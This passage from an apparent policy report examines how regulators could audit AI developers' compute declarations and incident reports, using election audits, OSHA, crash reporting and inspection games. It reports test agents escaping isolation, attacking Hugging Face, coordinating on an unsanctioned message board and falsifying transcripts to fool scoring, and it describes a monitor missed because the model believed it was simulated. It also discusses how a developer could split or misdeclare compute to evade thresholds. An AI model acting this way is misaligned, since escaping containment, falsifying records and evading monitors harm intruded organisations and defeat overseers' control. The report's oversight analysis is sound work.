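In simulations, some based on India's 2014 election, this reduced the number of ballots sampled by a factor of up to almost 1,000. The largest savings depend on a central body that can see the evidence from every seat and decide where to sample next. Countries that share responsibility for an AI developer may be reluctant to create such a body.

### Audits of the 2024 American election

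Michigan used both designs after the 2024 election. State of Michigan's *2024 postelection recount and audit report confirms Michigan's elections are secure* (2025) counts 378 precincts in the procedural audits, which covered every county, and 166 in a separate statewide sample. Michigan Bureau of Elections' *2024 November General Election* (2025) reports that the statewide hand count of nearly 120,000 ballots added 11 votes for Kamala Harris and 10 for Donald Trump. The gap between them changed by one vote, so there was no sign of a small statewide error favouring either candidate.

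Other states also reported close agreement:

- **Georgia** hand counted 442 batches of ballots, and 381 matched exactly. Officials said the other 61 were within an expected margin of error, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024).
- **Pennsylvania** drew 55 batches from 32 counties and found seven discrepancies, none larger than two votes. Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report* covers only the race for state treasurer.
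- **North Carolina** concluded from its county audits that the machine counts were accurate (North Carolina State Board of Elections' *State Board Unanimously Certifies 2024 General Election* (2024)). It used the same design in March 2026, when 195 of 200 samples matched exactly, according to its *Post Election Audit Report March 2026* (2026).

Greenhalgh and Jefferson consider the evidence for the election's outcome weak, though they do not dispute the outcome itself. They argue that most states audit county by county and may miss small discrepancies spread across many places. They also object that Georgia never defined its "expected margin of error", and that Michigan audits only after it has certified the result. The Michigan Bureau of Elections confirms the timing and explains that state law keeps the ballots sealed until then.

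The officials' figures are good evidence that the machines counted well, but the critics are right about the design. For example, Pima County Elections Department's *Pima County Passes Hand Count Audit of 2024 Election* (2024) announced that the Arizona county's results were within the legal limits. Fifteen such announcements could not rule out a small error in the same direction everywhere. Michigan's statewide figures are evidence against such an error because they show the size and direction of the differences.

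### One model trained at five sites

Suppose a developer trains one model at five sites in five jurisdictions and uses 2.2×10^24 FLOP at each. The total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, but each local authority sees only 22% of the threshold. All five authorities could verify every record at their own sites and still not know that the model had crossed it.

Whether anyone notices depends on what the law counts. Suppose each site has 3,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, and the run lasts 30 days:

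| What the rule counts | Law | Does it cover this model? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for a model | EU AI Act, above 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Compute used for a model | California, New York and Illinois, above 10^26 FLOP | No, the total is too low |
| Speed of a computing cluster | US Executive Order 14110, above 10^20 FLOP per second | No, each site reaches only 3×10^18 |
| Customers of cloud companies | The same order, for foreigners training highly capable models | Only if a cloud company recognises its part of the run |

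President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The laws now in force count compute by model, which is the right unit for this problem. A rule that counts by site or cluster is easier to enforce locally, but a developer can avoid it by using more sites.

Even if the Commission counts compute by model, it still depends on the developer's figures for each site. If the developer declares 1.7×10^24 FLOP per site instead of 2.2×10^24, the declared total is 8.5×10^24, which is 1.5×10^24 below the 10^25 threshold. The chip-hour audit described earlier would work here, but the number of checks depends on whether the authorities cooperate.

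If each authority wanted to be 90% sure of detecting a fifth of the margin at its own site, it would need 59 clean checks, or 295 across the five sites. If the authorities pooled their results and counted any failure against the whole declaration, each would need only 12 checks. The developer would have the best chance of passing if it spread the false records evenly across the sites, but all 60 checks would still come out clean only 9.4% of the time.

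This requires all five authorities to take part. If the fifth refused, its site could hide up to 6.1×10^24 FLOP, four times the margin, and more checking at the other four would not help. Michigan had a similar problem in 2020, when some jurisdictions did not take part in its statewide audit. According to Greenhalgh and Jefferson, the state eventually called it an "exercise". In 2024, all 83 counties supplied the lists of ballots needed for the draw.

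### What cloud companies' records can confirm

If the developer rents its chips, the authority could ask the cloud companies for their billing and performance records. Erben and colleagues say these records could help confirm the type of work and the amount of computing available to the customer. A customer who has tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for a long period is probably training a large model. The authority can estimate the amount of computing with the hardware-based method, or get a more precise estimate from data traffic between the chips.

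Both estimates give only an upper bound on the size of the training run, because the customer may have used some of the time for something else. An upper bound below the threshold can clear a customer only if the customer has no other suppliers. In the five-site example, the 3,000 chips at each site could perform 7.8×10^24 FLOP if they ran at top speed for 30 days. If the developer rented each site from a different company, each company's records would show that the developer could not have reached 10^25 FLOP on that company's chips, even though the five sites together could have performed 3.9×10^25 FLOP.

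Erben and colleagues recognise that a determined developer could split its work among cloud companies in this way. They also note that the records are less useful as independent evidence when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or the same company.

Location is a further obstacle. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on partners such as the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. Honest developers might welcome this, but a dishonest one could leave out the records from one of its suppliers.

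### Sampling the chips of several owners together

Several owners can also contribute chips to one run. Shavit worries most about a government that forces its companies to do this.

By Shavit's figures, 771 chip inspections a year at a company with 100,000 chips would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP done entirely there. If ten such companies split the run equally, inspecting only one of them at that rate would give about a 21% chance. Inspecting all ten would restore the 90% chance but take 7,710 inspections a year.

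Shavit's remedy is to sample from the world's whole stock of chips, which, as noted earlier, would take about 232,000 inspections a year for ten million chips. The number grows roughly in proportion to the stock, so 20 million chips would need about 464,000. Shavit considers this practical only for the largest runs.

A worldwide sample may be harder to arrange than to fund, because it needs a worldwide list of chips and their owners, and governments would have to let an international body examine chips that their own companies or armed forces use. Shavit suggests reducing the intrusion by moving the selected chips to a neutral site after their owners remove storage and other sensitive parts.

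### One incident under several laws

The same incident can be reportable in one place and not in another. Suppose a California developer loses control of a model in March 2027, and the model's actions injure someone in Chicago. The developer must inform California within 15 days. It does not have to inform Illinois, where the injury happened, because that state's reporting duty does not start until 2028.

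If the same thing happened in March 2028, Illinois should receive a report within 72 hours, and California might receive its own up to 12 days later. Unless the reports shared a reference number, anyone adding up the two states' totals could count one incident twice.

States may also define incidents differently. According to CalMatters, California's current law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a realized catastrophic risk, defined as 50 or more deaths, more than $1 billion in damage or theft, or the use of certain weapons. If California adopts the broader definition in its November 2026 recommendations and another state keeps one as narrow as California's current definition, an AI agent that breaks into a company's network without injuring anyone would be reportable only in California. California's total would rise, which might make AI look more dangerous there.

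### Remedies and their cost in confidentiality

The easiest remedy is to give each model and each incident a single number, which the developer would have to quote in every report to every authority. Authorities could then tell that five reports concern the same model, or that two concern the same injury. The number reveals little, although a new one might tell other governments that a company had started a large training run. The scheme's main weakness is that a developer can leave the number off to hide a site.

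A pooled register would go further and collect each site's or customer's compute in one place. It would expose the five-site run immediately, since the five entries would add up to 1.1×10^25 FLOP. Every participating government would also see how much compute each developer uses and where, and a single leak could reveal all of it.

The authorities could disclose less by sharing only the total. The first authority adds a large secret number to its figure and passes the result on. Each of the others adds its own figure in turn, and the last returns the sum to the first, which subtracts the secret number. In units of 10^24 FLOP, if the secret number were 73, the authorities would pass on 75.2, 77.4, 79.6 and 81.8, and the last would return 84. Subtracting 73 leaves 11, so all five learn that the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP without seeing each other's figures. Two authorities could still work out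 the figure of the one between them by comparing the number it received with the number it passed on, and the method cannot detect an authority that enters a false number.

Under mutual recognition, each authority accepts the others' reviews. This appeals to governments and companies because hardly any confidential data crosses a border. But as in a group audit, the authorities would have to share the size and direction of each discrepancy, not just whether each review passed. They would also have to agree on tolerances, or a developer could place its most doubtful work under the most lenient authority.

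A joint sample gives the strongest assurance for the fewest checks, and it can work without moving the evidence. In Michigan and Pennsylvania, local election officials upload a list of their ballot batches, software draws one random sample for the whole state, and the officials examine the selected batches themselves. For compute, each authority could disclose only its site's total chip-hours, keep the detailed records itself, and return the results for the chip-hours drawn. The other authorities would still learn the size of the site, which a government may regard as a military secret, and they would have to trust the local inspectors or be allowed to watch them.

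Some governments will refuse to join. The EU could respond by assuming that the chips at any site closed to inspectors ran at top speed, unless the developer can provide other good evidence. If the fifth site in the example were closed, it would count as 7.8×10^24 FLOP instead of the declared 1.7×10^24. The total would rise to 1.46×10^25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission. The rule might penalize an honest developer for its host government's secrecy, but it would also give that developer a reason to train somewhere more open. It would not affect sites the developer had not disclosed.

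## Incidents that were never reported

An inspector can check a compute report against the total capacity of the developer's chips, but has no such total for incidents. Nobody knows how many incidents a developer should have had last month, so the inspector can't tell from a count of three, or zero, whether the report is honest.

An authority also has no complete list of incidents to sample from. If it draws a random sample of the incident reports it has received, it learns whether those reports are accurate, but it cannot find incidents that nobody reported. To find those, it has to search records in which they left a trace, such as a developer's logs, test transcripts, complaints, or other companies' records. California's SB 53 does not provide for such a search. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,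 concludes that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack began on 11 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company found out. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems. Investigators following up that alert found stolen credentials on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

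The alarm that started OpenAI's investigation was therefore about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection to the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

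OpenAI then let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they were not supposed to have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which left out earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to its own systems.

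Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. It searched 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed them on 30 July. By then the company had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

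In August, while putting together transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, earlier than the other three. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. A Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

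Outside evaluators found some incidents themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during one of the institute's tests. According to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*, Transluce, an independent research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website. It also saw unusual activity on other government sites but could not trace all of it to OpenAI.

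Hugging Face noticed an attack that OpenAI had overlooked, so an authority that relied only on the developer's alarms could have missed it. Anthropic found intrusions that two of the victims had overlooked, and an authority that relied only on complaints would have missed those.

### Definitions as triggers

A reporting law applies only to events that meet its definition of an incident, so the definition works as a trigger. If an event falls outside it, the developer owes no report and a regulator has nothing to select. When California's governor signed SB 53, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) described reportable incidents as including "cyberattacks or unsafe behavior by autonomous AI systems". The statute is much narrower. In the text held by AGORA, a "critical safety incident" is any of four things, and it is doubtful that the 2026 break-ins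 were among them:

| What SB 53 covers | The attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No known injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not | Probably not |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No known injury | No known injury |
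| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably not |

The second row depends on the scale of the harm. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is a listed cause of catastrophic risk, so the type of event fits. But nothing suggests that the harm came near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

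The fourth row is more open to dispute. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. The agents were trying to fool the software they believed was scoring their test. A lawyer could call that either deceiving the developer's monitoring or cheating in an exam. The law also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion might not apply. By contrast, Anthropic reported that its models never tried to conceal what they had done.

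State officials seem to think the reporting rules have a gap. CalMatters reported that Newsom asked in September for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as these. The recommendations that followed in November would widen the definition of a reportable incident and shorten the reporting deadline. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether either company filed one.

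Three of the four parts of the definition depend on what harm followed, which the developer may not be able to know. When Anthropic published its first account, it was still trying to contact one of the three organisations. A definition based on conduct, such as a model entering a system without permission, would let a developer decide from its own logs whether an incident qualifies. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has proposed something similar, with developers monitoring models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

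That would cover the break-ins but leave out some of what OpenAI later found. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* describes "agent spam", which is models posting on other people's websites, for example by using public wiki pages as message boards. Agent spam may not bypass any security or reveal any secrets, but someone still has to clean it up.

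The number of incidents can vary greatly with how an incident is defined. OpenAI's July announcement concerned one attack. An update a week later mentioned four accounts on other services that its models had used during the same incident. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported more incidents, and later that month OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, the number of organisations has since passed 100, and the company expects its review of about 50 petabytes of data to take months.

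California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, gives a different figure in his November lawsuit, which says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figures cannot be reconciled because one counts organisations and another counts losses of control. A regulator comparing two developers' totals would first have to establish what each had counted.

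SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but does not define the word. If Anthropic's January incident had been reportable, the 15 days would have begun in August. If a developer never searches its transcripts, it might never discover an incident, and the 15 days might never begin.

### How many transcripts a random check needs

Suppose a developer keeps transcripts of 200,000 test runs and 20 of them contain an incident. An inspector who picks one transcript at random has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding an incident. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector would need to check about 27,800 transcripts, according to the detection formula. The simpler version of the formula gives about 30,000, which is slightly too many because the sample covers 14% of the list.

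| Incidents among 200,000 transcripts | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 200 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 5,900 |
| 20 | about 27,800 |
| 5 | about 90,000 |
| 1 | 190,000 |

A sample that finds one incident can also miss most of the others. A sample of 27,800 would contain about three of the 20 incidents on average, and the inspector would know little about the other 17.

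Reading 27,800 transcripts is hardly practical. At ten minutes each, it would take one person more than 4,600 hours, or over two years of full-time work. Even ten minutes is optimistic, because the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and many of the transcripts METR examined were millions of tokens long.

Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. Six of 141,006 runs were affected, so an inspector would have had to check about 55,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the seven affected runs now known were the only ones in the wider collection of 481 million transcripts, the inspector would have had to check about 167 million transcripts for the same chance.

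Sampling test environments instead of individual runs can make unreported incidents much easier to find. All four incidents took place in environments built by the same outside partner, where a configuration mistake had left internet access open. Four of the seven runs were repeats of a single test. An inspector could therefore look for open connections, which are more common than break-ins. Suppose the 200,000 runs came from 200 environments with 1,000 runs each, and five environments had internet access by mistake. Testing the connection once in each environment would take 200 checks and find all five, provided that the settings had not changed between runs. The inspector could then concentrate on the 5,000 runs in those environments. This method works only for incidents whose preconditions somebody has thought of.

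### Screening first, then sampling what is left

Companies that search millions of transcripts use software to pick out the suspicious ones, and reviewers read only those. This directs reviewers to the transcripts most likely to show incidents, but finding no incidents is weak evidence that none occurred unless someone also checks the transcripts the software didn't flag.

Lawyers have the same problem when they must hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read. Software ranks the documents, people read the ones likely to be relevant, and the lawyers then draw a random sample from the documents they discarded, a step called an elusion test. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack's 2013 glossary of technology-assisted review defines elusion as the fraction of documents identified as irrelevant that are in fact relevant.

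For incidents, it could work like this:

1. Software gives each of the 200,000 transcripts a risk score, and reviewers read the 2,000 with the highest scores. Suppose those contain 16 of the 20 incidents.
2. The inspector draws 3,000 transcripts at random from the other 198,000 and reads them.
3. If any contain an incident, the screen has missed something, and the inspector finds out what those cases have in common, adjusts the screen and runs it again.
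4. If none do, the inspector calculates how many incidents could still remain. For a 95% confidence limit, the highest plausible rate is about three divided by the sample size, here one in 1,000.

This takes 5,000 readings instead of 27,800, and it finds 16 incidents instead of about three. The elusion test is the weak part, because with only four incidents left among 198,000 transcripts, the sample would include one of them just 6% of the time. An upper limit of one in 1,000 would still allow for as many as 198 missed incidents, in which case the reviewers would have found fewer than one in 12. Lawyers have the same problem when relevant documents are very rare. Even if a million random checks of Anthropic's 472 million unflagged transcripts found no incidents, about 1,400 could still have been missed.

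An elusion test is therefore good at showing that a screen misses a common kind of misbehaviour, but poor at ruling out a few grave events. METR used a similar check in a case that suited it. The files from the agents' message board contained about 20 million entries, and METR worked only with the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual prefix. METR and an OpenAI researcher then looked at the other 18.8 million, which didn't appear to be deliberate communication, although most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat.

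METR also started from a second record, the agents' message board, to check whether it was missing transcripts. Its first batch of about 285 transcripts came from an OpenAI search for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR then drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that its collection covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Financial auditors look for unrecorded sales in much the same way. The method needs two records of the same events, and it cannot find agents that communicated elsewhere, as some did.

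Another way to test a screen is to check whether it finds known incidents. Anthropic's wider search found all four, which is reassuring but not strong evidence. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic designed this search after it knew what the incidents looked like. If an inspector hid 60 realistic examples among the transcripts and the screen caught them all, the inspector could be 95% confident that the screen catches at least 95% of similar incidents.

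A screen can have a blind spot for a particular kind of incident. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have noticed the first three incidents it disclosed. The monitor would have flagged two but would probably have missed the worst, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. This was because the model kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

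Comparing two screens that tend to miss different incidents can help estimate how many both have missed. Suppose one screen reads everything and finds 16 incidents, another reads only the actions and finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second screen caught 12 of the first screen's 16, or 75%. If it also caught 75% of all incidents, there are 20 in total, of which the two lists together contain 19. The estimate will be too low if both screens tend to miss the same incidents.

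Inspectors also need to check any reviewers that are AI models. METR relied heavily on agents running one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. One of those agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate lies, but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

### Workplaces that report few injuries

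American workplace inspectors have dealt with self-reported incidents for decades. Employers keep a log of injuries and illnesses, and many send a yearly summary to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). From these, OSHA calculates a rate:

Rate = serious cases × 200,000 / hours worked

A case is serious if the worker had to miss work, do restricted work or change jobs. The 200,000 hours are a year's work for 100 full-time employees. A plant with 200 such employees and eight serious cases therefore has a rate of 4.

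If OSHA inspected only the workplaces with the highest rates, an employer could avoid a visit by leaving injuries out of the log. Its Site-Specific Targeting directive of 2023 therefore draws on four groups:

- **High rates.** These workplaces appear to be the most dangerous.
- **Rising rates.** Their injury rates have gone up over several years.
- **Low rates.** OSHA picks a random sample, to check whether their records are accurate.
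- **No report.** OSHA also picks a random sample of employers that should have sent a summary and did not.

AI incident reporting lacks the last two groups. Covered employers must complete OSHA's yearly summary even if nobody was hurt, so OSHA can identify those that sent nothing. SB 53 requires a report only when there is an incident, so a developer that had none looks the same as one that never searched or kept quiet. A law could require every frontier developer to file a yearly count of incidents, even if it is zero, along with the number of test runs, how many it had searched and how. This would provide a denominator for the developer's incident rate and show whether a zero was based on 500 transcripts or 481 million.

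Because there are so few frontier developers to choose from, California could apply OSHA's four groups to each company's test environments, research teams or outside evaluation partners.

Checking records against each other is not enough if the employer controls all of them. A 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA audited the injury records of about 250 of 130,000 high-hazard worksites a year, and that its inspectors did not routinely interview workers. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners GAO surveyed had felt pressure to give insufficient treatment so that an injury would not have to go in the log.

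Outside records gave a better idea of how many incidents went unreported. Since 2015, most employers under federal OSHA have had to report amputations and hospital admissions within 24 hours. OSHA received 10,388 reports of severe injuries in the first year. After comparing them with sources such as workers' compensation claims, it estimated in 2016 that employers might be failing to report at least half of such injuries. Injured workers have a reason to file claims whether or not their employers report the injuries. Organisations that AI agents break into have a similar reason to report, and can use California's public reporting portal, but they first have to notice the intrusion and work out whose agent it was.

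### Late and incomplete crash reports

Crash reporting for automated vehicles is closer to AI incident reporting, because a few technology companies hold most of the evidence. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order that requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting by having the system hand over control just before the crash. Companies initially had one day to report the most serious crashes, but NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in June 2025.

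The order also starts the reporting period when a company has notice of a crash, and NHTSA defined notice to cover information from any source, including media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not ignore a victim's email on the grounds that its own investigation had not finished. The rule would still not require anyone to search old transcripts for incidents.

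The best-known violation was an incomplete report. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco just after another car had hit her, then dragged her while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and a further $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. A regulator that only counted reports would have missed the omission, because Cruise did file a report.

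Late reports are easier to find than missing ones, because anyone can compare the crash date and the report date on the form. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after receiving many reports months after the crashes they described. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection. If a company never reports a crash, there is no form to check, but NHTSA can still learn of it from police reports, insurance claims or injured people. Most serious crashes have such sources, but few AI incidents do.

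Penalties also affect whether companies report after missing a deadline. Fines under NHTSA's 2021 order could reach about $23,000 per violation per day, up to a maximum of almost $115 million. Because the fine can grow each day, a company that is late still has a reason to report today instead of next month. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a developer that is already late gains less by reporting.

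### Checking against candour

These checks could make developers less honest. Much of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins comes from companies that chose to search their records and publish the results. If every disclosure brings inspectors and lawsuits, the next company may decide not to search its records. METR acknowledges in its report on the OpenAI investigation that the work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this concern affected some judgements about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

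OpenAI's experience partly supports the objection. The company told the Attorney General's office about more than 80 losses of control, and when Bonta later sued, he described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". An OpenAI spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. A competitor with a similar number of incidents might decide to tell the state less.

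Aviation has partly addressed unreported incidents through confidential reporting. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report near misses and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA had tried to collect such reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing reports. The FAA also waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, did not act deliberately, and has had no violation in the past five years. The system has collected more than two million reports.

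The waiver protects pilots from the penalty for a violation, but it does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still detect the violation itself. The waiver works alongside enforcement because pilots who might be caught have a reason to report. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace, for example, knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, and can file a report to avoid a penalty. If the FAA never detected violations independently, pilots would have much less reason to report them.

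Suppose public disclosure of an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lost business and legal bills, and the fine for concealing it is $1 million. A developer that stays silent and is caught pays both. If the developer can only report publicly, silence costs less on average unless the chance of being caught is above about 83%. If it can report confidentially at a cost of $500,000, silence costs less only when that chance is below about 8%. Confidential reporting therefore lowers the chance of detection needed to make reporting the less expensive choice, but not to zero.

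Copying the aviation system would be harder for AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but very few companies could have sent an anonymous report of 700 agents attacking a website. Under SB 53, the state also knows who sent each report, and its Attorney General can sue. Because the reports would be voluntary, they could reveal new kinds of failure but not how common each one is, and NASA gives the same warning about its own database. To measure frequency, an authority would still need access to the underlying transcripts. METR has asked for something similar, according to The Decoder, including the ability to search training data to see how often similar incidents occurred.

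A confidential reporting system for AI would also need to separate near misses from incidents with victims. A model that tries to leave its test environment and fails harms nobody, and a confidential report could warn other developers about the weakness it tried to use. Once a model has entered another organisation's system, that organisation needs to know so it can change its passwords and check for damage. Anthropic notified its evaluation partner and the affected organisations three days after identifying its first three incidents, before telling the public. A law could require developers to notify affected organisations in every case, but waive the fine for a developer that found the incident before an inspector, a victim or a random check did, and reported it promptly.

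## Selection rules that companies can anticipate

A developer deciding whether to conceal an incident has to guess how likely an inspector is to find it. If it knows how the authority chooses what to check, it can guess well and may be able to move its violations to where nobody will look, so a selection rule has to work even on companies that know it. Mathematicians study this problem with inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

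### A simple inspection game

Suppose a developer can file a true report or a false one, and an authority can check the report or accept it. A check always exposes a false report. The payoffs below are invented, in millions of dollars:

| | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority checks** | Authority −1, developer 0 | Authority −5, developer −16 |
| **Authority accepts** | Authority 0, developer 0 | Authority −20, developer +4 |

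A check costs the authority 1, or 5 if it finds a false report and has to take legal action. An undetected false report earns the developer 4 and causes 20 in harm.

The authority's best rule is to check reports at random. If it always checked, the developer would tell the truth and the checks would be wasted money, but if it then stopped checking, the developer would start to lie. Checking in a regular pattern fails too, because a developer that knows the authority checks every fifth report can lie in the other four.

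To find the right rate, let *p* be the chance of a check. A developer that lies loses 16 with probability *p* and gains 4 with probability 1 − *p*. The expected loss equals the expected gain when 16*p* = 4(1 − *p*), so *p* is 20%. Avenhaus (2004) derives this condition for arms control treaties in *Applications of Inspection Games*. If the developer keeps its gain even when caught, the chance of detection times the penalty must be at least the gain, which is a stricter condition.

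The developer also chooses at random in this game, lying in one report out of 16. At that rate, the authority is indifferent between checking a report and accepting it. The rate depends only on the authority's costs, so if the penalty doubled to 32, the authority would check 11% of reports instead of 20%, but the developer would lie as often as before.

The authority can do better by announcing its rate and sticking to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who commits to a probability and lets a random device, such as a roulette wheel, make each decision. At a published rate of 20%, the developer gains nothing on average by lying, and at 21% it loses, so it tells the truth. The authority's average cost per report falls from 1.25 to 0.2, all of it from checks. Truthful reporting is also closer to what happens in real inspections, where inspected parties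 obey the rules in the vast majority of cases, according to *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification. Publishing the rate helps the authority as long as nobody can predict which reports it will check.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they reduce the benefit of reporting honestly. Suppose an honest developer has a 10% chance of being falsely accused and would lose 10 if it were. Under Avenhaus's formula, the chance of detection needed to deter lying then rises from 20% to 25%.

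Avenhaus also applied a game of this kind to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. The best share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, so if the fine is 20 times the fare, inspectors should check 5% of passengers. Munich's figures roughly fitted the formula, and in theory the fines should have covered the inspectors' wages. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was probably because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them, so the passengers checked were not a truly random sample, even though the inspectors checked about the right number.

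### Inspections that companies can count

In von Stengel's main model, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the company can count the visits. An inspection only catches a violation that is under way at the time.

Suppose an authority can carry out one inspection a year, a developer can commit one violation each quarter, and the penalty is four times the gain from a violation. The inspector should visit with a probability of 1/8 in the first quarter. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/7 in the second quarter and 1/6 in the third, and the inspector can visit for certain in the fourth. The developer obeys the rules until the visit, then violates them in every remaining quarter. On average, it gets away with 0.75 violations a year.

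The authority can avoid this by making a separate draw each quarter, with a 20% chance of a visit. After a visit in January, the chance of a visit in April is still 20%. This averages 0.8 visits a year, but the authority would make two or more visits in about 18% of years, so it needs spare staff. The authority can also inspect records that last, so that one visit can uncover violations from earlier quarters.

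### Fines under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes a large frontier developer under SB 53 if it fails to report an incident, fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million.

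Suppose an inspector found every unreported incident and a court always imposed the largest fine, $1 million. A developer that cared only about fines would still stay silent whenever silence was worth more than that. If the chance of detection were 10%, it would stay silent whenever silence was worth more than about $100,000.

These fines are small for a frontier developer. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that more than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $1 million over the past year, citing the company's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. Together, those customers paid at least $1.9 billion. If concealing an incident kept one of them for another year, the extra revenue would match the largest possible fine for one violation. Even if a court counted 80 unreported incidents as 80 violations,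 the fines could not exceed $80 million.

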